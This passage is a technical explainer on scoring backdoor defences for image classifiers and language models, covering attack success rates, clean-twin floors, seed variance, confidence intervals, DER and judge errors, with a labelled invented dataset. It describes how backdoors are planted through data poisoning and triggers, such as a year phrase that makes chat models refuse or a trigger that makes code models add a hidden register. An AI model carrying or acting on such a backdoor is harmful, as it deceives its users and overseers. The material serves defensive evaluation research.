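# Reporting how much a backdoor defence mitigates: percentages, seeds and confidence intervals

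## What a backdoor defence experiment measures

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into a machine-learning model. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model produces the output the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the training examples and, in the most common version, replace the correct answers to those examples with the answer they want. The model then learns to link the trigger to the attacker's answer. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) lists two other routes, malicious training code and direct edits to the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). A defence is any procedure for stopping the trigger from working.

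The best-known image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They used a network that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied training photographs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the stop signs in the copies, labelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. This network classified 90.3% of test stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on photographs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary photographs would have noticed little difference.

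In a language model, the trigger can be a single word that an attacker uses to make the model refuse requests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, fine-tuned several open chat models (trained them a little further) on instructions, some of which contained a trigger and were paired with a stock refusal. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, then refused 94.5% of prompts that contained one such trigger and 2.5% of prompts that did not.

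### What the rates count

The main measure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted refusals and the model refuses 124 of 200 triggered prompts, the ASR is 62%. Papers usually also report clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both measures. Each is the number of matching outputs divided by the number of inputs tested.

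Clean accuracy matters because a defence can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model. The refusal experiment of Li and colleagues shows a milder case of this trade-off. Pruning, which deletes part of the network, cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.0%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.66 to 11.95. Fine-tuning as a defence left perplexity unchanged and the ASR at 70.1%. Which defence did better depends on how much damage to ordinary use is acceptable, so the ASR alone is not enough to compare them.

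An ASR also counts every output that matches the attacker's target as a successful attack, whatever caused it. A language model with no backdoor still refuses some prompts, because they touch on a subject it was trained to avoid or because it misreads a harmless request. It also answers some questions wrongly and complies with some harmful requests. Measuring how often such outputs match the target requires training a clean twin, a model made with the same recipe and seed but without the poison, and testing it on the same triggered inputs. The rate at which the clean twin shows the target behaviour on those inputs is the floor.

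How high the floor lies depends a great deal on the behaviour. Li and colleagues ran triggered inputs through four chat models in their original state, before any poisoning:

| Target behaviour | Rate in the original models, trigger present |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.13% to 1.25% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 51% to 57% |
| Answering a harmful request | 16% to 83% |

The floor is small enough to ignore for the stock refusal, but not for harmful requests. The 83% is for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the poisoned versions of that model reached between 86% and 94%, so at first sight most of the "successful attacks" would have happened without any attack.

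That comparison is only rough, however, because an original model is not a clean twin. With no trigger in the prompt, the original Mistral model answered 84% of the harmful requests, while the poisoned versions answered between 51% and 62%. Something in the fine-tuning had made the model more likely to refuse in general. Part of the shift may come from the poison, which taught the model to treat prompts with and without the trigger differently, and part from the fine-tuning itself. Separating the two effects would require a clean twin that had the same fine-tuning, and its floor might well be far below 83%.

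Image classifiers have floors too, usually lower ones. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained clean twins for a range of attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The twins they accepted had attack success rates between 0.6% and 4.5%. They rejected any twin above 5%, so the upper end of that range partly reflects their cutoff. The floor is higher when any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Gu and colleagues also tried such an attack. The yellow square made signs harder to classify even for their honestly trained network, which misclassified 18% of signs with the square and 10% of signs without it.

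### One experiment, in order

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, standardises experiments into four stages, which are data preparation, attack, defence and evaluation. Adding a clean twin, the same model trained without the backdoor, takes one more training run.

The experimenter first chooses a trigger, a target behaviour and a poisoning rate (the share of training examples to alter), then picks the examples at random and alters them. A rate of 10% is common in image experiments. In a dirty-label attack, the experimenter also replaces the correct answers on those examples with the attacker's answer, as with the stop signs. In a clean-label attack, the experimenter adds the trigger only to examples whose correct answer is already the target, and leaves the answers unchanged. On the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zeng and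 colleagues found that a defence called CRoW reduced dirty-label attacks to an average ASR of 15.6% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. An ASR after defence therefore applies only to the defence and attack that were tested together.

Training on the altered data then produces the victim, the model with the backdoor in it. The next step is to train its twin, which Xu and colleagues define as the same run with every poisoned example restored to its original. The recipe, training schedule and data order match the victim's, so only the poison differs. The BackdoorBench software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of their twins had about ten poisoned images in their training data, and they checked each twin's ASR before using it.

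Then the experimenter runs the defence on the victim. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, typically by pruning it or training it further. About a third change the training process, and a few clean the data beforehand. When the defence works on a finished model, "before" and "after" refer to the same victim. A defence that acts during training has no finished victim to repair, so the "before" model has to come from a separate run on the same poisoned data with the defence switched off.

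Last comes the testing. The victim, the defended model and the twin all receive the same triggered inputs, which gives three rates:

- the poisoned baseline, P: the ASR of the backdoored model before any defence;
- the defended rate, D: the ASR of the same model after the defence;
- the floor, C: the rate at which the clean twin shows the target behaviour.

All three models also receive ordinary inputs, to measure clean accuracy. The triggered test inputs should have a correct answer other than the target, since otherwise a correct answer counts as a successful attack. This may partly explain why the original models in the table above got sentiment "wrong" about half the time. With only two labels, a test set that included both positive and negative reviews would produce roughly that figure.

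Testing a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger also shows how much of a backdoor's effect comes from the weights, the trigger, or the two combined. Zeng and colleagues did this for three dirty-label attacks on the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT, measuring the margin between the model's internal scores for the attacker's label and the original one. Adding the trigger to a clean model's input moved this margin by 0.3 to 0.7. Poisoning the weights moved it by at most 2.9 on inputs without the trigger. Together they moved it by 15 to 27. A test on ordinary inputs therefore reveals almost nothing about the backdoor, and a test of the clean model on triggered inputs measures only the trigger's own effect.

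### The invented data set

Xu and colleagues use the word installation for one complete repetition of the experiment: drawing the poison, training the victim and its twin, and running the defence. Two installations with identical settings give different rates because each involves random choices, such as which examples receive the poison and in what order the model sees the data. A random number generator makes these choices, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same choices, at least on the same software and hardware, and a new seed gives new ones. In the example below, each installation has its own seed.

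This example uses invented data. An attacker wants a chat model to refuse whenever a certain word appears, and any refusal counts as a successful attack. Some of the test prompts are borderline, so even a clean model refuses them. The experimenter runs five seeds and tests every model on 200 triggered prompts. The rates are in percent.

| Invented data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
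|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned baseline, P | 62 | 48 | 9 | 71 | 39 | 45.8 |
| Defended rate, D | 14 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 11.6 |
| Clean twin's floor, C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.4 |

On average, the victims refuse a little under half of the triggered prompts, the defended models about one in nine, and the twins about one in sixteen. The defence evidently had some effect, but there is more than one way to turn these three rates into a single mitigation percentage.

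Seed 3 needs attention before anyone makes that choice. Its victim refused 18 of the 200 prompts and its clean twin refused 14, a difference that could easily be chance. After the defence, the victim refused 10, fewer than the twin. The backdoor had hardly any effect before the defence, so this run provides very little evidence about how well the defence removes backdoors.

Runs like this occur in real experiments. WaNet is an image attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. Using the settings supplied with BackdoorBench, Xu and colleagues counted the backdoor as working in 8 of 11 seeds. In language models, the outcome also varies widely with the trigger. When Li and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat write with a chosen sentiment, five kinds of trigger gave success rates from 5% to 65%, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

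### Spread and uncertainty

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between seeds, which the mean does not show. It is roughly the typical distance of a single seed's result from the mean. For the five defended rates in the invented data, it is 5.7 percentage points. It is 1.1 points for the twins, whose rates all lie between 5% and 8%, and 24.0 points for the poisoned baselines.

The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole study with five fresh seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. For the defended rates, that is 5.7 divided by 2.24, or about 2.5 points. More seeds shrink the standard error, because high and low results offset each other in the mean. They do not systematically shrink the standard deviation, because results still vary as much from seed to seed. Papers often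 print a number after a "±" sign without saying which of the two it is, and with five seeds the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the mean, built by a method that would capture the true long-run mean in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With five seeds, and under the usual assumption that results follow a bell curve, the range extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean. For the mean defended rate of 11.6%, the interval runs from 4.5% to 18.7%. This interval is for the average over seeds, so the result from a single new seed can easily fall outside it. Testing each model on 2,000 prompts instead of 200 would measure each model's rate more precisely, but it would not reduce the underlying differences between seeds.

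Xu and colleagues, for example, report that over eleven installations of the BadNets attack, their clean twins had clean accuracy 2.06 points higher than the victims had before any defence, with an interval from 1.90 to 2.23. The difference varied little across installations, and the interval is narrow enough to leave no real doubt that poisoning reduced the victims' accuracy.

The poisoned baseline in the invented data, by contrast, varies widely between seeds. Its mean is 45.8% and its confidence interval extends from 16% to 76%, a range that includes both weak and strong backdoors. Much of this spread is due to seed 3. Without it, the standard deviation of the baselines would fall from 24.0 to 14.3 points and their mean would rise to 55%.

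## Choosing the score and deciding what counts as a successful attack

The same defence can look excellent or mediocre depending on how the three rates are turned into a score. The simplest score is the defended rate itself, or residual ASR. It measures how often the trigger still works, which matters most to someone about to use the repaired model, but it doesn't measure how much the defence contributed. A residual ASR of 9% is a good result if the backdoor used to work 90% of the time. In seed 3 of the invented data, it would mean that the rate had not changed, because that victim refused 9% of triggered prompts before any defence.

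The percentage-point drop, P minus D, measures the change, but its maximum depends on the attack. If a backdoor has an ASR of 40% before the defence is applied, no defence can produce a drop of more than 40 points. This makes it hard to compare drops between strong and weak backdoors.

Relative reduction divides the drop by P, which puts strong and weak backdoors on one scale. It treats an ASR of zero as the goal, although a model that nobody has poisoned may well have a higher rate than that. Floor-corrected mitigation divides the drop by P minus C, so the goal becomes the clean twin's rate. On the mean rates of the invented data, the four scores come out as follows:

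| Score (invented data) | Useless defence (D = P) | Defence tested | Perfect defence (D = C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual ASR | 45.8% | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Percentage-point drop | 0 points | 34.2 points | 39.4 points |
| Relative reduction | 0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Floor-corrected mitigation | 0% | 86.8% | 100% |

The relative reduction is 34.2 divided by 45.8, and the floor-corrected mitigation is 34.2 divided by 39.4. A perfect defence would score only 86.0% on relative reduction, because 6.4 of the 45.8 points are not caused by the backdoor.

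Relative reduction equals floor-corrected mitigation multiplied by (P − C)/P, the share of the baseline that the backdoor accounts for. Here, 86.8% times 86.0% gives 74.7%. A low relative reduction can therefore come from a weak defence or from a high floor. The poisoned Mistral model answered 94% of harmful requests. With a floor of 83%, a perfect defence for that model would achieve a relative reduction of only 12%.

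When the floor is close to zero, as with the stock refusal, the choice between relative reduction and floor-corrected mitigation hardly matters, because a perfect defence would score about 99% on relative reduction. Floor-corrected mitigation requires an extra training run for the twin, and it becomes unstable and can exceed 100% when P is close to C.

A pass mark is a poor measure of what a defence achieved because it reduces the result to a yes or no. Suppose an experimenter calls a defence successful if the ASR ends below 20%. In the invented data, seeds 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass, though seed 3 would have passed without any defence. Seed 4 ends at exactly 20% and fails, although its drop of 51 points is the largest of the five. It would have passed with one fewer refusal among its 200 prompts. A pass mark is reasonable when someone has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to use.

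### Scores that include accuracy

None of these scores registers damage to the model's ordinary work. For a benchmark of sixteen defences on image classifiers, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, added two ratios to the ASR. The first is the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR), the share of clean accuracy that the defence destroyed:

ARR = (clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

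Dividing the loss in accuracy by the starting accuracy adjusts for the difficulty of the task. A four-point loss is 4.4% of a starting accuracy of 91%, but 7.1% of a starting accuracy of 56%.

The second ratio depends on recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class after the defence. The recovery difference ratio (RDR) compares this with the model's clean accuracy before the defence:

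RDR = (clean accuracy before − recovery accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

Zero is the best result for both ratios, but RDR reflects a failure that the ASR does not. After a defence, the model can assign a stop sign with the attacker's sticker to the attacker's class, the correct class or another wrong class. The ASR counts only the first outcome, so a defence can bring it to zero while the model still misreads most signs with stickers. Dunnett and colleagues found only one defence in their survey, SAU, whose proposers had measured recovery.

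The difference can change which defence looks best. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested its own pruning method, IMS, and other defences on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate. It also varied how many clean images per class the defender had. The table gives medians for IMS and two fine-tuning defences, in percent.

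| Clean images per class | Defence | ASR | RDR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IMS | 5.6 | 38.9 | 17.3 |
| 2 | FT-SAM | 4.6 | 55.3 | 19.0 |
| 2 | SAU | 1.9 | 57.7 | 23.5 |
| 100 | IMS | 4.2 | 21.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | FT-SAM | 3.3 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | SAU | 2.3 | 37.1 | 4.5 |

Of these three defences, SAU has the lowest ASR and the worst recovery with either amount of data. An RDR of 57.7% means that the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images was about 42% of the accuracy it once had on clean images. General damage to the model probably explains part of this shortfall, since SAU's ARR is also high with two images per class. With 100 images per class, the ARR is 4.5% but the RDR is still 37.1%, so most of the shortfall in that case is specific to images with the trigger.

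Even a perfect defence may not reach an RDR of zero. The honestly trained road-sign network of Gu and colleagues would score about 9%, because the yellow square alone raised its error rate from 10% to 18%. As with the ASR, the clean twin's result is a fairer target than the ideal value.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines ASR and accuracy in one number. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced it together with FT-SAM:

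DER = [max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, accuracy drop) + 1] / 2

The drops are fractions between 0 and 1, though papers usually print the result as a percentage. DER is 1 if the ASR falls from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy. It is 0 if accuracy falls from 100% to zero and the ASR stays the same. The two "max" terms count any rise in ASR or accuracy as a drop of zero. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying such rises are rare.

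A defence that does nothing has a DER of 50%. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, which alters a model only if it finds signs of a trigger, left one model unchanged, with an ASR of 99.06% and a clean accuracy of 93.01%. Its DER for that attack was therefore 50.00%. Its average DER over ten attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 64.49%. A reader who assumes that a useless defence scores zero will think this average is much better than it is, because it is less than a third of the way from 50% to a perfect 100%.

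Like the percentage-point drop, DER depends on the strength of the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FT-SAM cut the ASR of a standard BadNets attack from 99.90% to 0.21%, for a DER of 97.74%. A variant of the attack that moves every image to the next class had an ASR of only 27.81% before the defence. FT-SAM cut it to 2.09%, for a DER of 60.99%. No defence could have scored more than 63.9% against this variant. In the invented data, if clean accuracy did not change, the defence would score 67.1% and a perfect one 69.7%.

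The DER formula gives one point of ASR the same weight as one point of accuracy. Against the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into each image, a defence called ABL cut the ASR from 97.71% to 0.10%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 74.31%. The DER was still as high as 89.24%, though few people would want a classifier that had lost 19 points of accuracy. Reporting the ASR and clean accuracy side by side lets readers decide how to weight them.

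Anyone who wants to compute DER should copy the formula from the original paper. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, print it correctly. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, cite both earlier papers but print a different formula:

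(max(0, ΔACC) − max(0, ΔASR + 1)) / 2

This is almost certainly a misprint. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, pruning followed by fine-tuning left the ASR at 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.81% to 93.68%. For these values, the printed formula gives −49.94%, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 they state for DER. The original formula gives 49.94%, the value in their results table. Their scores therefore appear comparable with those in other papers.

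### What counts as a successful attack

Every score that contains an ASR depends on how the experimenter counts successes. For an image classifier this is simple because a program can compare the model's label with the attacker's. A language model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, so the experimenter has to choose which ones count. The narrowest rule counts only the exact sentence the attacker trained into the model. A broader rule counts any refusal, and an even broader one counts any response that isn't a useful answer.

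One researcher's blog post shows how much this choice can change a result. The researcher repeated two removal methods from *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on tracing backdoors inside language models, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary and poisoned instructions taught both models to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained the phrase "Current Year: 2024". The researcher then applied each removal method and tested the models on 256 prompts that were not in the training data.

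The first method, ablation, switches off the attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contribute most to the backdoor. With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 produced the exact sentence for 65.2% of triggered prompts, down from 99.6%, but the ASR was still about 99% when every refusal was counted. Reading the outputs showed that 58 of the 256 contained some variation on "We are sorry", which the exact-sentence rule does not count. The ablation had therefore changed little except the wording. The method had some effect on Qwen, where the exact-sentence ASR fell from 99.2% to 74.2% and the numbers of good and wrong answers both rose.

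The second method computes the average activity of those same heads on poisoned prompts and subtracts it from the model's internal activity at one layer. This worked far better by the exact-sentence rule, reducing ASR by 95% on Llama-2 and 75% on Qwen. But at the layer with the lowest ASR, 69.5% of Llama-2's answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." These answers were not counted as successful attacks because they lacked two words of the attacker's sentence.

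To measure whether the models were useful again, the author sorted outputs into four categories:

- good: an appropriate and accurate answer;
- strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small typing errors;
- wrong: an answer that contains a falsehood, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction;
- refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

The author then defined a behavioural attack success rate as 1 minus the ratio of the share of good answers after the defence to the share expected from the model when there is no trigger. The rate is 0% if the model gives good answers as often as expected and 100% if it gives none. The table shows the results for the second method at the best layer for each model.

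| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers after the defence, trigger present | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Behavioural ASR before the defence | 100% | 99.5% |
| Behavioural ASR after the defence | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction in exact-sentence ASR | 95% | 75% |

The behavioural reduction is, in effect, floor-corrected mitigation with a very broad definition of a successful attack, which counts every answer that is not good. By that definition, Llama-2 has a poisoned baseline of 100%, a defended rate of 69.5% and a floor of 34.4%. The drop of 30.5 points is 46% of the 65.6-point gap between the baseline and the floor. The floor comes from the same model's answers to prompts without the trigger, not from a clean twin, so it includes any harm that the fine-tuning did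 to ordinary answers. The author found that Qwen's ordinary answers had become worse.

Correcting for the floor is essential with a definition this broad. Llama-2 fails to give a good answer to about a third of ordinary prompts, so even a perfect defence would score only 66% on plain relative reduction. The floor is close to zero with the exact-sentence rule, because a clean model would hardly ever produce that sentence by chance.

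The behavioural rate measures whether the model works normally again, as RDR does for images, so strange and wrong answers also count against the defence. A method that removed the backdoor completely but left the model giving such answers would score badly. The fall from 95% to 46% therefore does not mean that half of the apparent improvement was the backdoor still working in another form. Counting refusals of any wording comes closer to measuring whether the backdoor still works. A paper could report both measures, since someone who intends to use the repaired model needs to know both.

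The counting rule also affected which layer was chosen for the defence. Choosing by exact-sentence ASR led to layer 20 of Llama-2, which was much worse than layer 11. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. Ablation made both models worse on prompts without the trigger, and on Qwen the damage began with only two heads switched off.

This blog post has a single author, covers one trigger, one target sentence and two fairly small models, and reports no repeated training runs, so its exact percentages may not carry over to other backdoors. The finding that an exact-sentence rule misses reworded refusals is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the outputs.

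A backdoor can remain even when a correctly counted ASR is near zero. Lin and colleagues cut the ASR of four image models to zero, but it rose again after they fine-tuned the models on clean images, to 7.6% in the worst case.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Counting refusals of any wording requires a judge, and papers increasingly use another language model. The blog post's author used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and checked it by labelling 280 outputs by hand. The two sets of labels differed on 24 outputs. After reading the judge's reasoning, the author decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and the hand labels on 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the hand labels. Both figures are probably too high, since they assume that every matching label was correct, and the author settled the disagreements alone.

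Whether an error rate of about 5% matters depends on the score. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the real refusals and mistakes a share f of the other outputs for refusals. If the true refusal rate is R, the judge will on average report

observed rate = sR + f(1 − R) = f + (s − f)R

If s and f are the same for the victim, the defended model and the clean twin, the constant f disappears whenever one observed rate is subtracted from another. Each difference then shrinks by the same factor, s − f. The observed floor-corrected mitigation is

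(s − f)(P − D) / [(s − f)(P − C)] = (P − D) / (P − C)

so the judge's errors cancel out. Relative reduction has a rate, and not a difference, in its denominator:

(s − f)(P − D) / [f + (s − f)P]

The extra f makes this smaller than the true value. If the judge misses some refusals but never labels other responses as refusals, f is zero and the relative reduction is unaffected. The percentage-point drop shrinks whether or not f is zero.

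The cancellation fails if the judge treats one of the models differently, which is most likely to happen with the defended model. A defence can make a model produce unfinished or incoherent text, which a judge may wrongly count as refusals. It can also make the model word its refusals in new ways that the judge misses. The table applies both kinds of error to the mean rates (in percent) from the invented data, with scores computed before rounding.

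| Judge (invented data) | P | D | C | Relative reduction | Floor-corrected mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 45.8 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| s = 95%, f = 5% for all three models | 46.2 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 66.6 | 86.8 |
| The same, but f = 15% for the defended model | 46.2 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 47.5 | 61.9 |
| Misses half of the defended model's refusals, otherwise no errors | 45.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 87.3 | 101.5 |

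In the second row, equal errors lower relative reduction by eight points and leave floor-corrected mitigation unchanged. In the third row, the judge counts some of the defended model's broken outputs as refusals, so both scores fall far below their true values. The last row resembles the exact-sentence rule in the blog post. The defence changes the wording of the refusals, so the judge misses half of them and the defended model appears to refuse less often than a model that never had a backdoor.

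A single accuracy figure for the judge cannot rule this out. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 98% of the time on fluent outputs and far less often on damaged ones. The remedy is to label a separate sample of outputs from each of the three models, ideally without knowing which model wrote them, and to estimate s and f for each. The experimenter can then work back from each observed rate to an estimate of the true one:

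true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

With small samples, the estimates of s and f will be rough, which makes the corrected rates uncertain too. Even so, a few dozen labelled outputs per model would probably reveal an error as large as the one in the last row.

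## Why the percentage can swing or pass 100%

Floor-corrected mitigation is 86.8% when calculated from the mean rates in the invented data, but between 77.3% and 200% when calculated separately for each seed.

| Invented data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P − D, in points | 48 | 38 | 4 | 51 | 30 |
| P − C, in points | 56 | 40 | 2 | 66 | 33 |
| Floor-corrected mitigation | 85.7% | 95.0% | 200% | 77.3% | 90.9% |

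The average of the five percentages is 109.8%, which taken literally means that the defence removed more than the whole effect of the backdoor. The arithmetic is correct. The odd result comes from seed 3, where the victim refused only 2 points more often than the clean twin, and the defended model refused less often than the twin.

### When the value passes 100%

The formula for floor-corrected mitigation can be rewritten as

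(P − D) / (P − C) = 1 + (C − D) / (P − C)

If P is above C, the value passes 100% exactly when D is below C. How far it passes 100% also depends on the gap between P and C. A defended model that ends 2 points below the floor scores 103.6% if the gap is 56 points, as in seed 1, and 200% if the gap is 2 points, as in seed 3. The value is highest when D is zero, where it equals P/(P − C). This maximum is 116.2% for the mean rates of the invented data and 450% for seed 3. For the poisoned Mistral model that answered 94% of harmful requests, it would be 855% with a floor of 83%.

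The gap between P and C measures the backdoor's strength, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses it this way. If P equals C, there is no measured effect to remove and the percentage is undefined. If P is below C, the gap is negative, and a defence passes 100% by pushing the rate above the floor. With P at 6%, C at 7% and D at 9%, the formula gives 300%, even though the defence made the model refuse more often.

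Relative reduction equals 1 − D/P. It cannot pass 100%, because D cannot be negative, but it has no lower bound. If P is 1% and the defence leaves the model at 5%, the relative reduction is −400%. Some published results are slightly negative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, attacked models that write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The trigger made the models add a hidden register that copies the circuit's input. The defence ONION, which deletes the word that looks most out of place in a request, raised one model's ASR from 87.82% to 88.46%. The relative reduction is therefore −0.7%, from a difference of one task out of 156.

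A score with a fixed end point also has a ceiling of 100%. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scores a method by the share it closes of the gap between baseline and perfect performance, and no model can do better than perfect. But a score measured against a clean twin can pass 100%, because the twin is an ordinary model with faults of its own and a defended model can do better than it.

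### Why a defended model can end below the floor

A defence may suppress the target behaviour in general, along with the backdoor. Suppose the defender fine-tunes the victim on borderline prompts paired with helpful answers. The model will then refuse fewer borderline prompts than the twin, which never had this training, and D will fall below C even if the measurement is perfect. Fewer needless refusals are an improvement unless the model also stops refusing dangerous requests. Testing both models on prompts without the trigger would reveal general suppression, because it affects those prompts too.

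Damage to the model can have the same result. Yang and colleagues tried an extreme defence that makes the model rely progressively less on the user's description of a circuit and more on a bare list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. The average ASR fell from 92.09% to zero, but the share of tasks the model solved fell from 45.94% to 17.10%. A clean model would hardly ever write this hidden register, so the floor is presumably near zero and the mitigation near 100%. With the higher floor in the invented data, a model that produced only gibberish would never refuse. It would score 116.2%, well above the 100% of a perfect defence, but its low clean accuracy would reveal the damage.

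The floor also varies, because each twin is a single training run. The invented twins refuse between 5% and 8% of the triggered prompts, with an average of 6.4%. A defence that brought every victim to exactly 6.4% would score above 100% in the seeds where the twin refused more than that, and below 100% in the others.

Finally, D can fall below C by chance because the number of test prompts is limited. In seed 3, the defended model refused 10 of 200 prompts and the twin refused 14. The 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is no evidence that the defended model really refuses less often. More test prompts would reduce this error but would not address the other causes.

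### A defended model that beat its clean reference

In the Verilog experiments, a defended model did better than the clean reference on code quality, though not on ASR. The defence Yang and colleagues propose gives the model two versions of each request, the full text and a short version with only the functional requirements, and favours the short version where the two lead to different predictions. They measured code quality by Pass@1, the share of tasks on which the model's first attempt passes every test. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the defended Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged a Pass@1 of 43.80% over three attacks, compared with 41.67% for the same model trained on clean data.

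Yang and colleagues suggest that the shorter requests are cleaner and so lead to better code. But at their default poisoning rate of 5%, the defence lowered the average score of this model's poisoned versions from 45.94% to 44.66%. The clean reference scored lower than the poisoned versions both with and without the defence.

The clean model's low score could be due to chance or to different test inputs. The model comes from a separate training run, and the gap of 2.13 points is only about three tasks out of 156. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the clean model's score alone is about 3.9 points. The clean model was also tested on requests without triggers, while the poisoned models were tested on requests with them. One trigger was the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", which might itself lead to better code. Running the clean model on the triggered requests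 would have removed this difference.

The largest reported gain, 8.90 points for CodeLlama-7B, may also come from scores that are not directly comparable. The defended versions of that model scored 43.18% and 47.62% against two of the attacks, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 156. The defended models were probably tested on fewer tasks than the reference.

Yang and colleagues do not report a recovery percentage, but it can be calculated from these scores. Recovery is the share of lost Pass@1 that a defence restores, calculated as the defended score minus the poisoned score, divided by the clean score minus the poisoned score. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the clean model solved 66 of 156 tasks, equivalent to 198 of 468 over three attacks. The undefended poisoned models solved 196 of 468. The table gives the recovery for each defence, with task counts worked out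 from the published percentages.

| Defence | Tasks solved, of 468 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 0% |
| Favouring the short version of the request | 199 | 150% |
| Translating the request into Chinese and back | 203 | 350% |
| Paraphrasing the request | 195 | −50% |
| ONION, one word deleted | 183 | −650% |
| ONION, five words deleted | 171 | −1,250% |

Poisoning lowered the model's coding score by only two tasks out of 468, so each task gained or lost moves the recovery percentage by 50 points. A recovery percentage makes no sense for a loss this small.

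There seems to be no published mitigation percentage above 100% for the ASR itself, so the claim that one is possible rests on arithmetic. Examples may be missing partly because common scores such as relative reduction and DER cannot exceed 100%.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models report such values when they isolate a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe performs a task, and measure its faithfulness. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) defines faithfulness as the circuit's score minus a floor, divided by the full model's score minus the same floor. The floor is the score with the relevant parts of the network switched off. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for one type of ambiguous sentence.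 The value moved slowly towards 100% as the circuit grew to include more of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers switch parts off, so the reference matters here as well.

### Dividing by a small number

Seed 3's percentage would be unreliable even if it were below 100%, because its denominator is so uncertain. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the victim's 9% this is 2.0 points, and for the twin's 7% it is 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 2.0² + 1.8², or about 2.7 points. The denominator is the 2-point gap between these rates, which is smaller than its standard error, so the true gap could easily be zero.

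This calculation treats the two models' errors as independent. Both models received the same prompts, so they may well have refused many of the same ones, which would make the estimated difference more precise. If the victim refused every prompt that the twin refused, the standard error would be about 1.0 point, which is still half the denominator.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to the statistics of ratios, gives a first-order formula for the error of a ratio. It assumes that small errors in the measured quantities have proportionally small effects on the result. In floor-corrected mitigation, P appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Writing M for the mitigation and SE for a standard error, and again treating the errors in the three rates as independent, the formula becomes

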